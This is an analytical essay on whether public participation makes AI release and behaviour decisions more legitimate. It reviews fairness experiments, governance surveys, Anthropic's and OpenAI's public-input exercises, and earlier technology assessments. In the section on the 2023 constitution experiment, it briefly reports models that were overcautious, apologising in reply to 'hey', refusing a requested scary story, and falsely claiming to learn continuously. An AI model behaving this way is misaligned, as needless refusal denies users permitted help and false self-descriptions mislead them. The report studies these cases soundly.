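Werner and Marien's *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022) draws on 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants in total. In all 12, people rated a process with public participation as fairer than one in which representatives decided, even when the result went against them. Only three used a group of citizens chosen by lot. In one, Dutch participants watched a cartoon about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. Some heard that the council had made the decision. Others heard that 40 residents chosen by lot had discussed the plan for a day, and that the council had then done what most of them wanted.

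According to Werner and Marien's appendix, the residents' involvement raised perceived fairness by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.13. In the second experiment, the municipality had to choose between paying for more police officers and paying for more social workers. Involvement raised perceived fairness by 0.24 and the preferred outcome raised it by 0.04. When the choice was which of the two to cut, involvement raised it by 0.07 and the preferred outcome by 0.09. Involvement did not matter clearly more to people who didn't get their preferred outcome than to those who did in any of the three cases.

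The process, then, seems to matter about as much as the outcome when people judge whether a decision is fair, though this varies a lot between subjects. The outcome seems to matter more when they judge whether to accept it. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, compared the two in 27 Swedish experiments, some of which Werner and Marien later reused. Getting the preferred outcome consistently affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Nine of the experiments involved real decisions, in which researchers gave high-school classes an average of $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise reports, from two survey experiments, that people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

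One of the Swedish comparisons illustrates how a large effect on fairness can become a small effect on acceptance. Adults at Gothenburg's central station read about a decision on whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. For some of them the voters had decided in a referendum, and for others expert administrators had. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was more than the 0.196 that came from getting the preferred outcome. But people who moved all the way from "very unfair" to "very fair" became only 0.378 more accepting, so the referendum's effect on acceptance by way of fairness was

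$$0.285 \times 0.378 \approx 0.108$$

A tiny effect in the opposite direction reduced the total effect on acceptance to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much, and most of that increase was unrelated to fairness. People who wanted the ban were happy to accept it when administrators made the decision.

A company or regulator that wants people to accept its release decisions will therefore gain more by making decisions most people like than by improving the procedure. That is a reason to find out what people want. When the public is evenly divided, though, half will dislike either decision, and a better procedure is almost the only way to make it more acceptable to them.

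Werner and Marien argue that a participatory process should be compared with the way decisions are normally made, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. This is sensible, but none of these experiments makes that comparison for AI models. They all compare public participation with decisions by politicians or public officials, whereas company executives usually decide when to release a model. Because nobody elected the executives, participation might add more legitimacy than it does for a town council. Or people might regard a new model as the company's own product and see no need for anyone else to be involved in its release.

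Random selection may also matter less to onlookers than to the people who design assemblies. Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021), in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people considered a process with a randomly selected mini-public more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone who wanted to take part. A company that cared only about appearances could therefore put a comment form on its website. This would cost less than an assembly and gain about the same acceptance, but it would give the company a much worse picture of what the public thinks.

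Greater acceptance of a decision is good only if the decision deserves it. Esaiasson and colleagues quote an earlier researcher's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". Their own results are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that people who dislike a decision are not so easily won over.

### Losing after an interview with an AI system

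In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues studied losers' consent in a process that an AI system helped to run. The decisions concerned a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should put domestic applicants first. They randomly assigned 181 American participants to four groups. One group gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Another explored a chart of other participants and could click on it to hear people explain their experiences in their own voices. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone voted and then learned that the decision had gone the other way.

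The chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller and less certain, at 0.34, which fits the Swedish finding that acceptance is harder to change than perceived fairness. The chart did not noticeably change anyone's position on the policies, so it seems to have helped people accept a result they still disagreed with.

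The interview made people feel heard but did little to raise their trust. Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, but among those who had, it raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted worse when the decision went against them. One participant described this in a follow-up conversation: "When it went my way... they must have listened." If this holds more widely, a company that interviewed thousands of people in depth before a release and then did the opposite of what they wanted could leave some of them unusually disappointed.

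To make each defeat believable, the researchers chose which participants appeared on the chart so that most of them disagreed with whoever was viewing it. People without the chart got a short summary of the result. The extra trust among people who saw the chart may therefore have come as much from evidence that they were outnumbered as from hearing human voices. The Irish experiment has the same problem, since people also learned from the assembly's verdict that they were outnumbered.

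All 181 people also took part in the process, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the millions who would only hear that others had taken part would react.

### Whom people want in charge of AI

Surveys about who should govern AI study legitimacy in another way, by asking people whose decisions they would trust. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages of features instead of giving an opinion on each feature separately. For example, one package might put safety first, under government authority, through an international agreement, while the other might put innovation first, let technology firms regulate themselves, and apply in only one country.

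The features in each pair vary at random. Over thousands of choices, government authority appears equally often with safety and with innovation, and equally often in national and international packages. If people pick the packages with government authority more often, government authority must be the reason. The method also makes it harder for people to give the respectable answer on every feature, because choosing one package means giving up whatever they like in the other.

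People chose packages that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than packages that put innovation first. They preferred government to firms by about 3 points, roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. That margin is narrow, even though pairs in which both packages had the same authority may have diluted it. Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The packages dealt with AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and people did not clearly prefer either authority for the workplace. No package offered a citizens' body.

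In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Nearly half rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems 10 out of 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems from seven options: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

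The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who picked an arrangement chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion, which is plausible for such an unfamiliar question, but people who disliked every option or wanted one that wasn't listed would also have chosen it. Either way, operating a powerful AI system is a different job from deciding whether the public should have access to it.

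*AI Governance*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that wants outside experts to have a real part in overseeing AI, reports that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. The survey reached 2,036 people online in late January and early February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

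The levels need some caution because they were lower in Fathom's previous survey, only a few months earlier. *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever* (Axios, 2025) reported figures of 55% for independent experts, 50% for technology companies and 42% for federal agencies. Trust in three such different groups is unlikely to have risen by 9 to 16 points over one winter, so the question or the sample probably changed. The ranking, which was the same in both surveys, is the more useful result.

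### Wanting a say and preferring experts

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) concluded that Americans wanted "a voice in how AI develops" as well as guardrails designed by independent experts. Responses to the 2026 survey were similarly mixed. When people had to choose, 53% favoured shared decision-making about AI and 35% favoured leaving it to companies. Yet community input in AI decisions was among the positions Fathom describes as "yes in principle, not my priority". Only 43% rated it as very important, compared with 90% for child safety.

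These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Fathom's earlier question was about whom people trusted to make sure that AI developed "with proper guardrails", which is at least partly a technical job, and people can trust experts with the facts without leaving the value questions to them. The word "independent" probably also increased trust in the experts, because AI companies employ plenty of experts and people trusted the companies less. None of the three surveys offered the choice of a group of ordinary citizens with expert advisers, which might have satisfied both wishes.

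In the Swedish experiments, people's acceptance of a decision rarely depended on whether experts or elected representatives had made it, although Fathom's respondents were almost twice as likely to trust experts than elected representatives. The countries and subjects differed, but what people say about experts in general may still be a poor guide to how they react when an expert makes a decision they dislike.

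The two wishes conflict if the experts recommend a release and the citizens want to delay it. Someone must then make the final decision, and none of the surveys asked who that should be. The 43% for community input suggests that many Americans would not push very hard for the citizens to make it.

### The missing experiment on a model release

None of these experiments tested how people react to the release of an AI model, but the Irish design would be easy to adapt. Respondents would read about a new model that is very good at finding software flaws, and say whether the company should release it now or wait 60 days so that hospitals can repair their systems. They would then read that the decision had gone against them. The researchers would divide respondents into nine groups, varying who made the decision (the company's executives, a government agency or a panel of independent experts)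 and whether a mini-public had recommended the same decision, recommended the opposite or not met.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. In Ireland, σ was 2.58 for acceptance, and an assembly whose advice prevailed was worth 0.58 points. With those values *n* is about 310, so nine groups would need about 2,800 people. That is twice the size of many ordinary polls and well within the means of any frontier AI company. An effect half as large would require four times as many people.

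Participants in a tenth group could read that no mini-public had met but that a poll had found most people disagreed with them. If they accepted the decision as readily as those who read about a mini-public, the mini-public would add nothing to acceptance beyond showing them that they were in the minority. Other groups could get the decision they wanted, which would separate the effect of the process from the effect of the outcome.

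"Acceptance" would also need a more practical meaning than in the Irish study, since people cannot refuse a release. The researchers could ask whether respondents would cancel a subscription, sign a petition or support a law that took release decisions away from the company.

People who read an invented story may react more calmly than people who have just lost a tool they rely on, or whose hospital has just lost its records. A company that convened a mini-public before a real release could run a better test by telling a random half of a survey sample about the mini-public and then asking the whole sample what they thought of the decision.

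## Experiments in writing AI rules with the public

AI companies have also asked members of the public to help write rules for their models. Anthropic ran a well-documented exercise of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI ran an international one in 2025. Both covered how a chatbot should behave after release, but not whether a company should release it. They are still relevant to release decisions because they show in detail what a company does with the public opinions it collects.

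### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles for how a model should behave. Anthropic employees wrote the early versions. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries to bring public input into decisions about AI, to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

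The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They did not discuss anything with each other. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in trial runs without examples had been confused about what to write.

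Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement.) Moderation cut the statements to 275. The researchers then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, and merged those that overlapped to get 75 principles. For example, the statement "AI should be respectful" became the principle "Choose the response that is most respectful".

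That odd wording suits the training method, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. For each prompt in a database, an AI model picks which of two possible responses better fits a principle. The model being trained then learns from these choices which kind of response to give. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, which had 58 principles. Both used the same data, number of training steps and random seeds, so any differences between the models should come from their constitutions.

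### How the researchers measured consensus

Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. In this case it found two, with roughly 65% and 35% of the participants. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the probabilities that a random member of each group *g* agrees with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

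The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when everybody in every group agrees. The table gives invented examples.

| Support in the 65% group | Support in the 35% group | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.45 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 100% | 73% | 91% | 0.73 |

In a simple vote, the first statement would narrowly beat the second. Group-aware consensus puts the second well ahead, because half of the smaller group doesn't support the first. This protects the smaller group from a majority that could otherwise win every time.

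Neither of those statements would have entered the constitution. The lowest score the researchers accepted in collecting their 95 ideas was 0.723. To reach that, a statement needed support from slightly more than 85% of each group, or from at least 72.3% of one group if everyone in the other agreed. That threshold is much higher than a majority vote, and higher than the two-thirds rule some assemblies use.

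The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 86% support in each of two groups scores 0.74 and is included. If the software had sorted the same votes into three groups, again with 86% support in each, the statement would have scored 0.64 and been excluded.

Chance also affected which statements near the cut-off passed. If all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 on average, with about 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, true support of 85% could easily be measured as 75% or 95%, enough to move a statement across the cut-off.

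The bigger limitation is that the method leaves out questions on which people disagree. The rejected statements included two of the researchers' own 21 examples, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won over both groups, so the constitution doesn't address how to weigh the two, and the model's approach has to come from somewhere else.

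Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". That may be too hopeful, because most of the winning statements are ones that hardly anyone would oppose, such as that an AI should be honest, friendly or "least nasty". They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about what it means in practice.

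### Choices the researchers made

The researchers made all of the many decisions involved in turning the votes into a finished constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's own account, is unusually frank about this.

The first decision was to admit only people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues thought this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much weaker condition than reading about it and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American. The sample also did not take account of race.

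The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as statements that seemed technically infeasible or were about the product's capabilities instead of its values. One such statement was "The AI should report illegal activity", which it removed because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but a participant might have meant that the company should build a model that could report illegal activity.

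The researchers chose 95 because they had counted that many distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They knew that training worked with a document of that size and did not want to risk a very different one. They say there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. With 60 ideas, the public constitution would have been blander still, and with 150 it would have included more statements that one group disliked.

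Merging similar statements mattered too. If dozens of people independently wrote that the AI should be truthful, the idea might end up in only one or two principles. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", so training reflected the company's emphasis better than the public's. Anthropic says its team debated keeping the duplicates, which would have preserved majority opinion better in some sense, and that it is still not sure it chose correctly.

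The team also trained both models on the same database of prompts, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". A principle about people with disabilities can't have much effect in training if few of the prompts concern disability. The first versions of both models were so overcautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier inappropriate responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Participants didn't vote on that weight, although it probably affected the models' behaviour more than most of the 75 principles.

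None of this suggests that anyone rigged the result, and the researchers published the data. Somebody has to make such decisions in any process that turns a thousand people's opinions into a trained model. But the people who make them have a good deal of power over the outcome, and in this case many of them worked for the company.

### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. It contained less about some of the things Anthropic's staff cared about, such as not giving the impression of medical authority.

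The models themselves differed less than their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), accuracy | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating (see below) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers gave the models questions without enough information to answer them, and checked whether the models relied on stereotypes. The public model relied on them less across all nine dimensions tested. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

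The last two rows of the table come from human raters, who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The 22-point gap in the last row is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it inconsistently. They call the measure "harmfulness" in the table, which would make Anthropic's constitution the worse one, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would make that constitution the better one. They then write that the gap means people found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more *helpful*. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

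"Harmlessness" is more likely the correct label, because raters chose the better response and a higher score means more wins. If so, the public constitution may have made the model very slightly less safe. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time, so the effect is small under either label.

The constitutions' effects are clearer in individual responses. The public model explained at length that the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to give a view. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, which the other model told. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", but most voters presumably did not intend it to stop the model from telling scary stories on request.

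Another principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was learning continuously and getting smarter with more data. The other model correctly replied that it could not learn in this way. The public constitution contains several principles about honesty, but it doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. These examples are hand-picked from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how common such replies were.

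### Whether the model obeyed its constitution

Huang and colleagues say they had no measure of how closely a model follows its principles, so the experiment did not directly test whether the public model did what the public had asked. The bias, mathematics and harm tests were standard ones that would have been the same for any constitution.

A participant in this experiment who voted for "The AI should admit to flaws" had no way to learn whether the trained model admitted to flaws more often than before. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to give the public power over AI. A legislature can check whether officials are applying a law, and a voter who wins a referendum usually finds out whether the government carries it out.

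Later researchers have started to fill the gap. *SpecEval* (2025) measures how well models follow the rules their developers publish. In *C3AI* (2025), Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues tested constitution-trained models on one principle at a time. The models did well on principles about what to avoid but poorly on those about what to aim for.

Unfortunately, people seem to prefer positively worded principles. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had an AI model choose between responses according to 185 different principles, positive ones such as "most reliable" matched human preferences better than negative ones such as "least unreliable". More than half of the principles in the 2023 public constitution were positive. If the same pattern holds for the model trained on that constitution, the public worded most of its principles in the form that this training method is worst at getting a model to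 follow. The two teams trained different models, so this is a guess, but anyone repeating the experiment could check it fairly cheaply.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI instead compared its existing Model Spec with public opinion to look for places to change it. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.

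OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, with four possible responses to each. Participants, who never saw the Model Spec, ranked the responses and explained their choices. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI found that the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

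Using specific cases improved on the 2023 experiment, because people who all want an AI to be "fair" may still want different answers to a question about abortion. But the 80% doesn't mean that the public approved 80% of the document. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random guessing would have produced 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the AI model that applied the Model Spec had learned from data on human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may have come from that training rather than from the text.

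The company then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, while an AI system looked for patterns and tested which new wording would bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The researcher caught points the AI system missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more people.

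OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted proposal concerned political content. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. This clarification is useful, but it is unlikely to have met any objection within the company.

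Participants got less of what they wanted on two bigger questions. Many favoured letting the chatbot write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the first because of the danger of targeting individuals politically on a large scale. The October edition still bars the chatbot from writing a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI had already been open to erotica in principle but postponed it until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

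OpenAI has a good argument on political targeting. Participants judged one request at a time, and a persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless. The danger comes from sending ten million such letters, which nobody asked participants about. The briefing in a deliberative poll would have raised this risk. The exercise therefore gives little idea of what people would want after thinking about it, and following the results automatically would have been a mistake.

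OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It lists this among the study's limitations, along with the concern that people may not accept a heavily automated process as legitimate.

### The reasons behind people's preferences

OpenAI later published more of what participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria, some supplied by the researchers and some written by participants, for good and bad responses to 986 requests. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Both are sensible, but a chatbot can't fully satisfy both.

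To turn such lists into a score, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5 out of 10, it counts for 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else saw, also counts for 10. Few people would choose a voting rule that gives one enthusiastic person as much weight as 16 people who care moderately. The researchers say there may be better formulas.

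They also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request, and warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. When they tested the scores on new responses with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. A company can apparently learn what a crowd wants on average much more reliably than what any one person in it wants, but that average may not satisfy people in the minority on a question.

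### Smaller exercises

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop and test methods for gathering public input, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's collective alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, which makes a single survey a weak basis for a lasting rule. Some found that people they had recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, which matters when interpreting the 80% figure from 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before it revised the Model Spec in February 2025.

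A June 2023 exercise was more closely related to release. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public. The top-ranked statement was about not relying too much on systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Participants ranked good oversight above any particular risk and were least concerned about excessive regulation.

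OpenAI had agreed in advance to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the report and respond to it. Six participants also met the company to discuss their worries. The report recommended that companies test for overreliance and monitor a model's effects after deployment. A company could make either of these part of its release process, so this exercise produced more usable advice on release than the much larger effort to write the constitutions. But OpenAI could keep its promise to respond without changing any of its tests.

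Anthropic has gathered opinions on a much larger scale by having an AI system interview about 81,000 Claude users on their hopes and fears for AI. Interviews can bring out concerns that a fixed questionnaire would miss. But users are the wrong group to consult for a decision about risk, because many of the people a model could harm never use it.

In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the 2023 experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a completely new constitution, which its own staff had written with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, without repeating the public vote.

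### Participation without power

Critics suspect that companies use such exercises to win approval while keeping all the power. Cohen and Suzor (2024) make this case about Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's programmes in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. The company decides which questions to ask, when to ask them and which recommendations are feasible, so it can leave out anything that threatens its business. They quote a classic 1969 article on citizen participation, which warned that consultation allows "powerholders to claim that all sides were considered" while nothing changes.

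They also distrust consensus itself, because a process that looks for agreement can hide that some people were absent or gave up arguing. The 2023 experiment is a mild example. Its method recorded the disputed statements and then discarded them, although they are still available in the published data.

The companies have several replies. Anthropic argues in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design and that a written constitution lets outsiders see which values a company has chosen. The disability principle is an example of such a blind spot. OpenAI says it invests in public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Its decision on political targeting suggests that a company sometimes has good reasons to overrule the people it consults. Huang and colleagues never claimed to have solved the larger problem,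 and they warn that their work could do harm if it distracted from public input into companies' governance decisions, or if people assumed their method was already suitable for those decisions.

The critics are right about power, since the company could ignore the result in every one of these exercises. None of them therefore gets past Level 1 of the Democracy Levels. It is less clear that the exercises win the companies much approval. In the Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies, people were hardly more willing to accept a decision if the government had consulted an assembly and then overruled it. Anthropic also published a list of its own doubtful decisions, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have found an easier way to get it.

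A company's response to inconvenient public demands is a fairer test of its sincerity. There is little evidence on this, because the exercises have rarely produced such demands. OpenAI's participants mostly asked for fewer restrictions, which would hardly have hurt its sales. Nobody has yet asked a large group of people whether a company should earn less money for the sake of safety and then tracked how the company responded.

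Before consulting anyone, companies could publish the grounds on which they would reject a recommendation, which would meet part of the objection. OpenAI's concern about mass manipulation would be a good ground. If OpenAI had listed it beforehand, critics would have had less reason to suspect the company of keeping the advice it liked and finding reasons to drop the rest.

Cohen and Suzor go further, arguing that people need to be able to challenge a company's decisions from outside, and that this requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent information. For a release, this would mean that a patients' group could see the test results, have its own expert review them, and appeal to somebody who doesn't work for the company. A thousand people voting on statements at home can't do any of that, because they never meet and their involvement ends when the survey closes.

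### From behaviour to release

Rules for behaviour overlap with release decisions only in the conditions of a release. Under the public constitution of 2023, a model should choose the response "least likely to be used for scams". A company could turn this into a test and refuse to launch a model that failed it. The company would have to decide how often a model may help a scammer before it fails, because the constitution's principles are for choosing the better of two responses and set no threshold for failure. The principle about not threatening humanity, which almost everyone supports, also sets no particular limit on risk.

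A constitution also affects what a model tends to do much more than what it can do. The two models in the 2023 experiment were almost equally good at mathematics. A principle against hacking may stop a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software from helping most criminals, as long as the model stays on the company's servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can train the principle away. Public rules for behaviour therefore offer the least protection when a company publishes a model's weights, which it can never undo.

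At least one participant in 2023 tried to raise the question of who should have access to a model, which is part of any release decision. The participant's statement said that people with a criminal record should not be able to use AI. The moderators removed it because they could not use it: a principle for choosing between two responses cannot restrict who uses the model.

The voting method could be used for release decisions, but it would have trouble settling whether to release a model. Suppose 80% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one want a company to release a model now, and everyone else wants it to wait. Overall, 66% want a release. The group-aware score is 0.32 for releasing the model and 0.12 for waiting, both far below the 0.723 cutoff for statements in 2023. A constitution can leave out a question that divides people, but a company has to either release the model or not.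 If neither option passes, the default applies, as it can under an assembly's supermajority rule.

The method would work better for finding conditions that both groups can accept. If 90% of each group agreed that hospitals should get the model 60 days before everyone else, the statement would score 0.81 and easily pass. People who disagree about whether to release a model may still agree on much of what should happen before its release, and a company could find that out in a couple of weeks.

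## Public debates on earlier technologies

Long before AI companies asked the public to help write rules for chatbots, governments consulted the public about other new technologies. They often asked questions closer to a release decision than any those companies have asked, such as whether farmers may grow a crop or clinics may offer a treatment, and on what terms. Organised public deliberation on whether and how to use a new technology is called participatory technology assessment. Denmark began holding these exercises in 1987. Britain held two large ones, on genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003 and on a fertility treatment in 2012. The organisers of both British exercises consulted people they had recruited as well as volunteers, and the volunteers were far more hostile to the technology.

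### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the country's parliament, developed the consensus conference, in which about 15 lay people study a technology, question experts in public and write a joint report. The 1987 conference covered gene technology in industry and agriculture, and later ones covered the mapping of the human genome, genetically altered animals, childlessness and gene therapy.

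The lay panel usually spends two weekends preparing, deciding what to ask and which kinds of experts to hear. The conference lasts three days and is open to the public, according to the board's own description in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*. Typically the experts answer the panel's questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examines them on the second before withdrawing to write its report. On the third day the panel presents the report. The experts can correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions. The report then goes to members of parliament.

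A consensus conference resembles a small citizens' assembly, but its members set the questions themselves and look for recommendations they can all endorse. A panel of fifteen is too small to measure public opinion, because chance affects the result even more than in an assembly of 40. The method is better suited to finding out which arguments remain convincing after two days of questioning by people with no stake in the answer.

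After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. That is an unusually concrete decision to follow a lay panel's report, but it is hard to know whether parliament would have made it anyway. To measure influence more systematically, Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and used a poll to find out how many Danes knew about the conferences. He concluded that participation should facilitate decisions, not replace the usual way of making them. A weakness of asking politicians is that they may not know what changed their minds, and they risk nothing by saying they listened to ordinary citizens. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, still found few empirical studies of whether such conferences made expertise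 more democratic.

The conferences' timing probably helped. According to an encyclopedia article, *Consensus Conferences*, the board starts work several months before parliament has to deal with an issue. A report can then reach politicians who haven't yet taken a public position and can follow its advice without admitting they were wrong.

The panel still depends heavily on what the experts choose to tell it. At the gene therapy conference in September 1995, experts told the panel that patents can't cover medical treatments. European patent law excludes methods of treating patients, but it allows patents on products that doctors use in treatment. A panel member who heard only the first half could easily have dropped the subject. The same could happen to a panel that asked an AI company whether its model could write a working computer virus and heard a truthful "no" that applied only to the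 version with safeguards.

Other countries copied the format with mixed results. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares a Swiss event on electricity and society with a French one on GM food, held a month apart in 1998. It concludes that the way organisers frame the issue at the start heavily affects how democratic the conference is. For example, a panel on "electricity and society" can question whether the country needs more power, which is mostly outside the scope of a panel on where to build a power station.

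### "GM Nation?"

Britain's debate on GM crops was much larger. By the late 1990s shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, scientists were arguing in public about the safety of GM potatoes, and campaigners were destroying crops in government field trials. The "mad cow" crisis had also damaged trust in official assurances about food. In 2001 a new advisory commission recommended an open process to decide whether farmers should be allowed to grow the trial crops commercially. The minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, committed the government to a "genuine, balanced discussion, and also to listening to what people say", according to *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) by Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who were the debate's official evaluators. The organisers could not afford to pay for an evaluation.

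In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to find out what questions the public had, and used what they heard to prepare material for the main debate. Eight of the workshops were with people who had not been active on the issue. The main debate, "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks from June 3, 2003. Anyone could attend the meetings, which included six large national events and more than 600 local ones, mostly organised by voluntary groups. About 20,000 people took part. The organisers also received 36,553 feedback forms, filled in on paper or online, with 13 questions about people's attitudes.

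Besides the open debate, the organisers recruited 77 people to reflect a cross-section of the population. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks looking into GM crops on their own while keeping diaries, and then met again. Rowe and colleagues say the organisers intended these "narrow-but-deep" groups as a check on the volunteers who came to open meetings.

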